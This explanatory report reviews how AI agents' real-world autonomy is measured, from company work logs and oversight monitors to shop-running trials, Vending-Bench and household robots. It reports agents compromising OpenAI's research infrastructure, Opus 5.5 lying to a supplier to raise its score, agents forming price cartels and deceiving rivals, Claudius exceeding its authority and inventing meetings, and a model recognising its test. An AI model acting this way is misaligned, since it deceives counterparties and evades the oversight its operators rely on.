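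With a success rate of 41.3%, an agent can already save a client time, provided that someone can tell good work from bad. If checking a deliverable takes an hour and a person has to redo every failed project from scratch, a project of median length would need an average of about 7.8 hours of human work instead of 11.5. The judges took only 11.4 minutes, but they could compare the deliverable with a professional's version, which a client wouldn't have.

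## Records of the work people hand to agents

The Remote Labor Index used projects from real clients, but researchers picked the projects, filled gaps in the briefs and gave every agent the same files. A company whose staff or customers use agents every day can study something closer to ordinary work. Its logs record what people asked for, what the agent did and when someone stepped in, and the company can use them to estimate how often the work succeeded.

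The logs contain tasks that no benchmark designer would choose, such as a half-explained request to find out why last night's experiment crashed. But people choose what to hand over, so different agents get different tasks, and an agent's success rate depends on those choices as well as on what it can do.

### How OpenAI estimates success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts records of other agents' work. The classifier judges whether coding agents succeeded at the tasks OpenAI's researchers gave them. The report groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, for example two to four hours, and calculates the success rate in each group.

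Both the successes and the working times are therefore estimates. METR pays people to do its tasks and times them, but OpenAI can't do that for thousands of requests its staff made while working. AI judges can also be too lenient: on the Remote Labor Index, one accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human judges did. The problem is probably smaller here because code is easier for a program to inspect than a 3D model, but any leniency would make the agents look better than they are.

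The September rates leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeeded, 40 clearly failed and 20 were uncertain. The reported success rate would be 50%, while the true one could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Uncertain outcomes are probably most common in work that requires judgment, so the reported rate mainly describes work that is easier to check.

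OpenAI also calls everyone in its research organisation a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Many of the tasks are therefore ordinary engineering, and only some are what a scientist would call research.

### Twice the success rate in seven months

OpenAI published a second report on 18 November with the same main title and the subtitle *The jagged frontier*. OpenAI estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimated share rose from 13% to 35%.

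The qualifier "on their own" matters a great deal in these figures. In September, OpenAI had reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. An agent that needs one short correction and then finishes a day's work has saved the researcher most of a day, but it hasn't completed the task alone.

The same distinction helps explain a claim that seems to conflict with the 35%. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system with clear instructions and a supervisor can manage much longer tasks than one that gets a vague message and no further help.

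Better agents may not account for the whole rise. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of it may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The success rate varies so much between kinds of work that a moderate change in the mix could matter:

| Kind of task | Completed by agents on their own |
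|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

The rates for technical questions and for building environments come from an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If half of a group of tasks were monitoring and half were writing code to run finished models, agents would complete 52% of them. If 70% were monitoring, agents would complete about 63%, even though their completion rate for each kind of task was the same.

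An agent that monitors a training run mostly reads measurements and reports anything unusual. The code that runs a finished model for users has to be correct and fast, and fit into a large system written by many other people. This probably explains much of the difference, though the monitoring tasks may also be shorter. Broader categories show a similar pattern. In TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the rates for August to October are 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

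### What researchers say people still do better

OpenAI's researchers told the company that people are still better than agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. According to Infobae, some said agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop", low-quality output that someone has to review closely before using it in a larger experiment. TechRadar also lists planning experiments as a weakness and reports that finished-looking work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

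The researchers also said where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. Those who work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, but said they developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

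These accounts rely on memory, and people may remember their own contributions best. Still, the pretraining researchers changed their account between two models released about two months apart, which would be surprising if they were only protecting their status. One researcher had no confidence that the human advantage in ideas would last.

OpenAI also classified the agents' logged output using Epoch AI's division of AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. All six kinds of use grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of the text the agents produced. Measuring by amount of text exaggerates the imbalance, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the code for a project can take thousands of lines.

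Researchers value the agents despite these weaknesses. OpenAI asked 101 staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. By October, each researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

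More agent time doesn't mean proportionally more research. When OpenAI reported in September that its agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human work, eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* objected that the company had not shown 3.1 times as much scientific output. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, but the company also had much more computing power than before. Hours don't measure quality either, because an agent that goes down a wrong path for six hours adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours solving the problem.

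### Google and Anthropic count different things

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at Google DeepMind, though some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work.

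AI nevertheless generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, according to an April 2026 report in The Decoder. Human developers then review that code. A model can write every line of a change and still need a person to point out halfway through that it is editing the wrong file. The share of code that AI writes can therefore approach 100% while the share of changes it completes without help stays low.

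Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a third measure, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. The company reviews work records, including internal chat messages, and rates each part of its research from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At level 4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude was at level 4 for 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, and none was at level 5.

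These numbers measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the companies. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate among tasks of a certain length that people chose to delegate. Google's figure implies that about 12% of code changes needed no steering or contribution from a person. Anthropic's 26% describes how people and AI divide the work, and supervision is part of the definition of level 4. None of the three companies has reported an area of its research in which people are no longer needed.

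### Horizons of minutes

Naam calculates 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google from records of this kind. The benchmark-based estimates he compares them with are almost nine hours and about six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer.

Those longer horizons are estimates, not direct measurements by METR. They come from a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR had tested, an extra five points on the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026, so a model scoring five points higher should reach about eight hours.

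METR's own results suggest a smaller gap. Its longest horizon for a public model is 27 hours at 50% success, which corresponds to between two and a half and seven hours at 80%, depending on how quickly success falls with task length. The 80% range is about 9 to 25 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. But if OpenAI's staff use stronger models than the public can, the benchmark figure for those models should be higher.

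A rough calculation shows where a horizon of minutes comes from. We can place OpenAI's two October success rates at the (geometric) middle of their time ranges, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draw METR's S-shaped curve through them. We can do the same for March:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success at 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
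| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October matches Naam's, partly by coincidence, since he adjusts the data first. Naam also finds that horizons for real work at OpenAI have grown much more slowly than benchmarks would predict. In the table, the 80% horizon also grew slowly, by less than a third in seven months. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. That is still slower than METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, but the gap is much smaller than at 80%.

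The two horizons grow at different rates because the curve became flatter. Agents improved proportionally more on longer tasks, so in October the length of a task made less difference to whether they succeeded. An 80% horizon is hard to interpret when other things affect success more than length does. If agents completed 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks regardless of length, and people delegated equal numbers of each, the overall success rate would be 52% at every length. There would be no 80% horizon, even though agents would be almost that reliable at monitoring.

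Mistakes in the estimated human times have a similar effect. If the records list a three-day problem as a ten-minute one, the agent's failure lowers the success rate for short tasks. The opposite mistake raises the rate for long tasks when the agent succeeds. The curve then looks flatter than it should, which usually makes the 80% horizon too short.

### Expertise, delegation and vague requests

A company's own experts may need far less time for a job than METR's testers, so the same job would count as shorter in the company's records. If the difference is tenfold, the most Naam allows for, his gaps shrink to about 3.3 for OpenAI and 4.1 for Google.

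This correction works only if OpenAI's time estimates refer to its own experts. The company describes the estimates as the time "a human" would take. If that means a skilled programmer who doesn't know the project, the records and METR's benchmark already measure time in nearly the same way, and most of the gap remains. The expertise correction is the largest considered here, so not knowing whether it applies leaves the true gap very uncertain.

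Delegation probably makes the agents look better than they are. People learn what an agent is bad at and stop asking for it, so the records contain too few of the tasks it would fail. Suppose a team has 50 easy tasks, of which an agent can do 90%, and 50 hard ones, of which it can do 20%. The team delegates all the easy tasks but only ten of the hard ones. The agent succeeds at 47 of 60, or 78%, although it could have done only 55% of all 100 tasks. If the records are selected this way, the horizon for all of a company's work would be even shorter than Naam's, and the gap larger.

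The effect on the trend can also go the other way. If a better agent can do 96% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones, the team may trust it with everything. It then succeeds at 68 of 100 tasks, so the measured success rate has fallen by ten points even though the agent has improved at both kinds of work. OpenAI says its researchers have delegated longer and higher-level tasks over time. Sorting tasks by length removes some of this effect, but a four-hour task can also become harder without becoming longer. Some of the slow growth that Naam finds could therefore come from researchers delegating harder tasks.

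Vague requests, impossible tasks and faults in the tools that agents use all lower the agents' success rate and make their horizon look shorter. Naam's figure of 16 minutes already allows for all three. Correcting for vagueness makes sense when measuring what an agent can do with a proper specification, but not when judging whether it could take a colleague's place, because colleagues get vague requests all the time and are expected to ask what the other person meant.

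Naam is right that an agent's benchmark horizon is a poor guide to what a researcher can safely let it do alone. His evidence for the exact size of the gap between the two is much weaker. A tenfold difference in expertise and a curve that is too flat could together explain most of the factor of 33, while selective delegation and a lenient AI judge would make the gap look smaller than it is.

### How much freedom people give their agents

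Records of agents' work also show how people supervise them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with agents that customers built on its models. For Claude Code, Anthropic measured how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

Half of these runs lasted less than about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one run in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat, possibly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and newcomers gave the agent smaller jobs.

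Anthropic points out that the growth was smooth across model releases. It concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Data from its own staff fit this view. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

The evidence for an overhang is suggestive at best. A 45-second run may be short because the agent finished the job, in which case more freedom wouldn't have changed anything. Users may also take weeks to try a new model on bigger tasks, so a real jump in ability would appear only gradually in the records. Anthropic contrasts the 42 minutes of the longest runs with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable because METR's figure measures how long the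 tasks take humans.

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of runs, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

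The likely explanation is that beginners check each step before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Experienced users may also give it harder tasks that need more correction. Either way, approving every step may not be very effective supervision. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a security newsletter article, reports that users approve 93% of agents' permission requests. Users must have reviewed some of those requests carefully, but someone who approves more than nine in ten can easily stop reading them.

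Claude Code also stops by itself, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops, asked about a vague or incomplete request in 13%, requested missing passwords or access in 12%, and requested approval in 11%. In almost a quarter of the stops, then, the agent was waiting for access or permission, which alone doesn't show that it couldn't do the work. When people interrupted, they most often did so to supply technical context the agent lacked or to correct it (32% of interruptions).

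Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls made by the customers' agents, such as running a command or sending a message. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and a person seemed to be involved in 73%. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications and tended to label calls as involving a person when none was involved, so the real share is probably below 73%.

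Irreversible actions can be rare per tool call without being rare per task. If they were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 tool calls would have about a 55% chance of taking at least one. But they are surely concentrated in certain jobs, such as answering customers' emails. Almost half of the calls were in software engineering, where people can undo most mistakes before the program reaches users.

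### What agents may do and what they can do

An agent can easily email a customer, but a company may still reserve that task for staff because nobody can take the email back. The 0.8% therefore mostly reflects which jobs people give to agents and what they allow agents to do. It is very weak evidence of how well an agent would handle irreversible decisions.

A developer can also change an agent's permissions suddenly by changing a default setting. In August 2026, Anthropic made a new automatic mode the default for most individual and team plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Instead of asking the user for approval, the software passes each tool call through a classifier that tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. The 20% and 40% figures from February date from when users had to turn on automatic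 approval themselves, whereas a new user can now give the agent far more freedom without choosing to.

Inside Anthropic, software does nearly all the supervision of AI agents. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. A monitor checked more than a billion actions that month, each before it happened, and blocked more than 20,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person.

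A low rate of blocked actions can mean that agents rarely try anything harmful, or that the monitor misses some of it. The distinction became important in July 2026, when OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service where it trained its agents, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

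## Running a shop and other work that lasts for weeks

In Anthropic's records of Claude Code, almost every run ended within 45 minutes, and then a person looked at the result and decided what to ask for next. A shopkeeper has to keep dealing with the effects of earlier decisions. Last week's order is still in the storeroom, customers remember yesterday's discount, and a bad price keeps losing money until someone notices it. Several companies and research groups have given agents whole businesses or similarly broad goals to test whether an agent stays coherent over a long period, meaning that what it does in the fourth week still fits what it learned and decided in the first.

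### A small shop in an office

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, set up a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose time horizon on software tasks was about 50 minutes, ran this shop for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit and not let its balance fall below zero. It could search the web, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office chat. An email tool let it order from wholesalers and hire people from Andon Labs to restock the fridge. Andon Labs also played the wholesaler, without telling the agent. Claudius kept notes because a month of messages wouldn't fit into the model's context window.

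Claudius was good at finding products. It quickly found two suppliers when someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and it started a pre-order service after an employee suggested one. It was much worse at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a fridge where staff could take the same drink for free, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Its biggest loss came from cubes of tungsten, a very heavy metal, after one employee asked for a cube as a joke and others joined in. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, bought a lot of them and sold them for less than it had paid.

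Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who according to one of them made up 99% of its customers. When that employee questioned the offer, Claudius agreed and said it would stop offering discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. A short test would have ended before this reversal and shown only the sensible answer. The model itself didn't change with experience, as it would with continual learning, so a lesson helped only if Claudius wrote it down and looked it up at the right moment.

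The strangest episode began on 31 March, when Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting in which security explained that someone had modified it for an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place, but afterwards Claudius went back to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode. The recovery isn't very reassuring, because it depended on a second false memory.

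### More tools, a manager and an illegal onion contract

Anthropic thought that better tools would fix many of these mistakes, and the second phase largely confirmed this. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on that phase, Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It got a customer database, a web browser, reminders and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. It could also take payment before ordering, but it still had to ask a person before buying anything.

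One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic. Weeks with a loss became rare, even as the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

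Claudius also got a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval Claudius needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. On some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that Cash shared Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. A third agent, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, was more useful, probably because it had a separate job.

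Customers could still manipulate the agents. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a security guard job at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay was below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the manager, it accepted a claim that an entire part of the company had voted one way, then announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive.

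Claudius could have looked up the law or the minimum wage, or asked a person at Andon Labs, which its original instructions allowed it to do for free. It didn't notice that it should check these decisions before committing to them. Short tasks rarely test whether an agent notices this, because the person who writes the task usually decides beforehand what the agent may do.

Claudius's profits also depended on who its customers were. Anthropic says it helped that its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Anthropic then lent the system to the Wall Street Journal, whose reporters were new to it and keen to break it. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The reporters had talked it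 into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven such machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). The latest news of the one at Anthropic comes from Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, who told Fortune in June 2026 that it was doing so well after six months that it had become a bit boring. He doubts that people could do much better. He may be right about this machine, but its customers are friendly and people stack its shelves. Petersson also has an interest in how well it does.

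### A simulated year

Nobody can rerun a month in a real office to see whether a different model would make the same mistakes, such as selling the cubes at a loss. Andon Labs had therefore built a simulated version, Vending-Bench, before the real shop opened. Some early models misread delivery schedules, believed that stock had arrived when it hadn't, and got stuck in loops. One tried to report the machine's $2 daily fee to the FBI. The limits of the models' memory didn't fully explain these breakdowns.

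In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder successor to Vending-Bench, an agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It looks for suppliers online, negotiates by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, weather, season and day of the week. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers may demand refunds. If the agent can't pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. Otherwise it lasts for 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the money in the bank at the end, averaged over five or six runs.

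| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

These results all date from September 2026, and most come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The best models use their tools as steadily at the end of the year as at the beginning. They also get better prices by bargaining or finding other suppliers. The main difficulty in this test therefore seems to have shifted, for these models, from staying coherent to doing business well.

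Agents still have a lot of room to improve. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, four times Astra's result. This estimate is weaker evidence than a human baseline, because people's actual results might be much lower. On a straight-line trend, the best score has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, agents would need almost five more years to reach $63,000.

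### Lies that raise the score

When a supplier was charging it $1.35 for a soda, Opus 5.5 told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. The competitor matched the false price. The lie improved the model's score, which depends only on the final balance. Andon Labs counts a statement like this as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

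In a version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. Inc. Russia describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks below $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it cut its price to $2.14 too. Sol then complained to the game's management and demanded a penalty for Opus 5. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times but never took part.

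A high balance can therefore come from conduct that would get a real manager sued. Dishonesty isn't necessary, though. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest score, never lied.

The models also recognized that they were in a simulation, which makes their scores and behavior harder to interpret. The clearest case is Claude Fable 5.2, which has by far the best result on the Remote Labor Index but came only 12th here. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), it recalled the benchmark's paper, including how the simulation calculates sales. It treated supplier bankruptcies and customer complaints as possible traps, placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and bargained weakly. If it kept its orders small because it was wary of traps, the ranking is weak evidence of how it would run a real business, though it may also simply be a poor negotiator.

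### Rent, staff and customers who don't come

Andon Labs has also had AI agents run real shops. In spring 2026 it signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card. Luna's job was to run a profitable shop there. It chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders said they wanted to learn what the agent can't handle and use those lessons to make better benchmarks.

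The shop, Andon Market, sells books, candles, games and a few snacks. Early on, Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth, according to Good Morning America. By September its $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. An SFGate reporter, quoted by Slashdot, was the only visitor when he arrived on a sunny afternoon. He had to buy his drink from Luna by phone while a human clerk stood at the counter.

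The loss is hard to judge without a human shopkeeper to compare Luna with. Five months' rent is $37,500, which would account for most of the lost money if Luna pays the rent from its budget. Many people would also lose money in their first months of running a gift shop at that rent. But Luna chose the stock and decided to sell through a telephone.

Luna failed to deal promptly with an employee who came late to 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but did nothing further until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. It then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Petersson thought a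 human boss would have acted much sooner.

Luna could apply the rule once it had found it, but nothing prompted it to look. A benchmark question makes it clear that an answer is needed, whereas a manager has to notice that the fifth late arrival is connected to a document from the spring. Backlund, the other founder, had told Good Morning America that Luna could do the basic tasks of shopkeeping individually.

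The human staff also fill in for the agent more than would be expected of an "AI-run" store. The clerk, Felix Carson, told IEEE Spectrum it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions, and Luna keeps asking him to pick up a coaster that is really an electrical cover. But he calls Luna a decent manager and praises its flexibility about time off.

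At the company's café in Stockholm, another agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the baristas warned that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026) relays these stories from Andon Labs in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. The baristas corrected the mistakes because they could see the kitchen, while Mona had to know or ask what was in it.

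### A test that an idle agent would win

Andon Labs' newest test removes the human staff. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December 2026, three models each invented and ran five real online businesses. They had $1,000 per business, a bank account, a browser, email and the ability to start further agents. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, the rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours. The businesses included a funeral programme printer and a translation service. All 15 lost money:

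| Model | Sales, five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. An agent that did nothing would have beaten all three, so the ranking barely measures business skill. Fable 5.2 at least found customers. Astra also refused to accept websites' terms of service, so some of its inactivity may have been caution about what it was authorized to do rather than incompetence. 77 hours is also very little time for a new company to find customers, whoever runs it.

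In the simulation, by contrast, every model in September's top ten turned $500 into more than $7,000. The comparison is rough because the businesses and most of the models differ. A plausible reason for the contrast is that the machine in Vending-Bench already has a location and passers-by who buy drinks at a reasonable price, whereas a real business first has to offer something strangers want and then get them to notice it.

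Agents may do better when the customer and the goal are already settled. The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) describes two founders in Helsinki who built two automated biology labs themselves, recorded what they had learned, and put an agent in charge of building a third. The agent has a budget of about $500,000, buys instruments and instructs contractors. This is a much larger responsibility than running a small shop, but the lab isn't finished and the account comes from the founders.

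### Several agents with one goal

The AI Village, which the non-profit Sage started in April 2025, gives several agents their own computers, a group chat and a shared goal to work on for days or weeks. The first goal was to raise money for charity, and four agents raised about $2,000 in a month. They then had to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. Twenty-three people came to the event in a San Francisco park, which a human volunteer hosted.

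The agents lost a lot of time searching for a contact list that one of them had invented, and blaming software bugs for what were probably their own misplaced clicks. Working in a group didn't reliably correct such errors, because an agent that reads another agent's false claim in the chat has little reason to doubt it. Claudius and its manager had much the same problem. These were 2025 models, and later ones operate computers far better.

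### What one long trial can tell us

Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and his colleagues have proposed making such trials a regular method, which they call open-world evaluations. Researchers give an agent a few long tasks in the real world and study closely what it did, instead of calculating a score from hundreds of short tasks. People may help the agent past an obstacle that has little to do with the ability being tested, as long as they report the help. In the first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it published in Apple's App Store with one human intervention.

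A single success is good evidence that an agent can do the job, but poor evidence of how often it would. An agent with a success rate of only 5% could still succeed on its first attempt. Repeating the trial is expensive and may change the conditions, because app reviewers can get used to dealing with an agent, as Anthropic's staff can.

A simulated year with GPT-6 Astra costs $810. The three-year lease for a single real shop, Andon Market, comes to $270,000, which would pay for more than 300 such runs. The models also change faster than the trial does. In August, Luna was still running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was already available in February, so the shop's results came from a model that was at least half a year old.

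Human help makes the results even harder to interpret. Andon Labs had to remind Luna of its own policy, so nobody knows how long the lateness would have continued otherwise. But the company couldn't responsibly have left the matter alone, because real people work in the shop. It formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends only on an AI's judgement. As the harm an agent's mistakes could do to people increases, responsible testers can observe less of what it does unassisted.

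## Robots in unfamiliar homes and workplaces

Andon Labs' agents could order tomatoes and hire staff, but people had to stock the shelves. A robot body would give an agent the means to stock them itself, but not the skill to do it well. AI systems are furthest behind people in physical work, and the gap is hard to measure because each company tests its own robots on different chores and uses its own definition of an unfamiliar setting.

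### From camera images to motor commands

Most of the robots in recent tests run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text, so it can recognise a towel or a fridge. They then train it on recordings of people steering a robot.

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model. It controls a simulated robot with a wheeled base, two arms and three cameras, one on the head and one on each wrist. The model receives a picture from each camera, the current positions of the robot's joints, and a learned code for the chore in place of a written instruction. A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the next 30 actions at once. Each action is a list of 21 numbers for the base, torso, arms and grippers. The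 robot carries out the first 26 actions at double speed, in less than half a second, and the model then repeats the process with new pictures.

The action expert begins with random numbers and turns them into a movement in 20 small corrections. To train it, the researchers take a recorded movement a and random noise ε, and mix them in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

x = tε + (1 − t)a

The network receives x, t and the robot's situation, and has to predict ε − a, the difference between the noise and the correct movement. Suppose a joint should turn by 10 degrees, the noise is 50 and t is 0.5. The mixture is 30 and the correct prediction is 40. Subtracting half of 40 from 30 gives back the 10 degrees. This method helps because a chore often has several good solutions. If half of the demonstrators reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, a model that learned the average movement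 would knock the cup over.

Other designs divide the work between models that run at different speeds. In Figure's *Helix*, a slow model interprets the scene and the goal, while a fast one issues motor commands 200 times a second.

Language models could learn from the huge amount of text already on the internet, but no comparable store of robot behaviour exists. Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, stresses this problem in Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. Someone usually has to steer a robot through each task and record it. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026), an annual contest in simulated housework, gives entrants 20,000 such recordings, totalling 1,950 hours.

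Figure therefore collects videos of people doing everyday tasks. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, the company's app takes in 30 minutes of video every second, so it gathers 1,950 hours in about 65 minutes. But a video of someone folding a towel contains no motor commands, and a person's hands differ from a robot's, so it wasn't obvious how much a robot could learn from such videos.

### Three chores in 30 homes

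In September 2026, Figure published a test of two versions of its model Helix 2.5. It trained both on the same recordings of three chores, but only one had first learned from videos of people. Both then controlled a humanoid robot in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where Figure had collected no data. The toys, towels and bedding were also new to the robot.

The Korean PyTorch forum's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) describes a test in which a humanoid robot did chores in 30 homes it had not seen before. The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or make a bed with two pillows and a duvet. It had one minute per toy and three minutes per towel. An unfinished chore earned no credit, and an attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

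| Chore | Without human videos | With human videos |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
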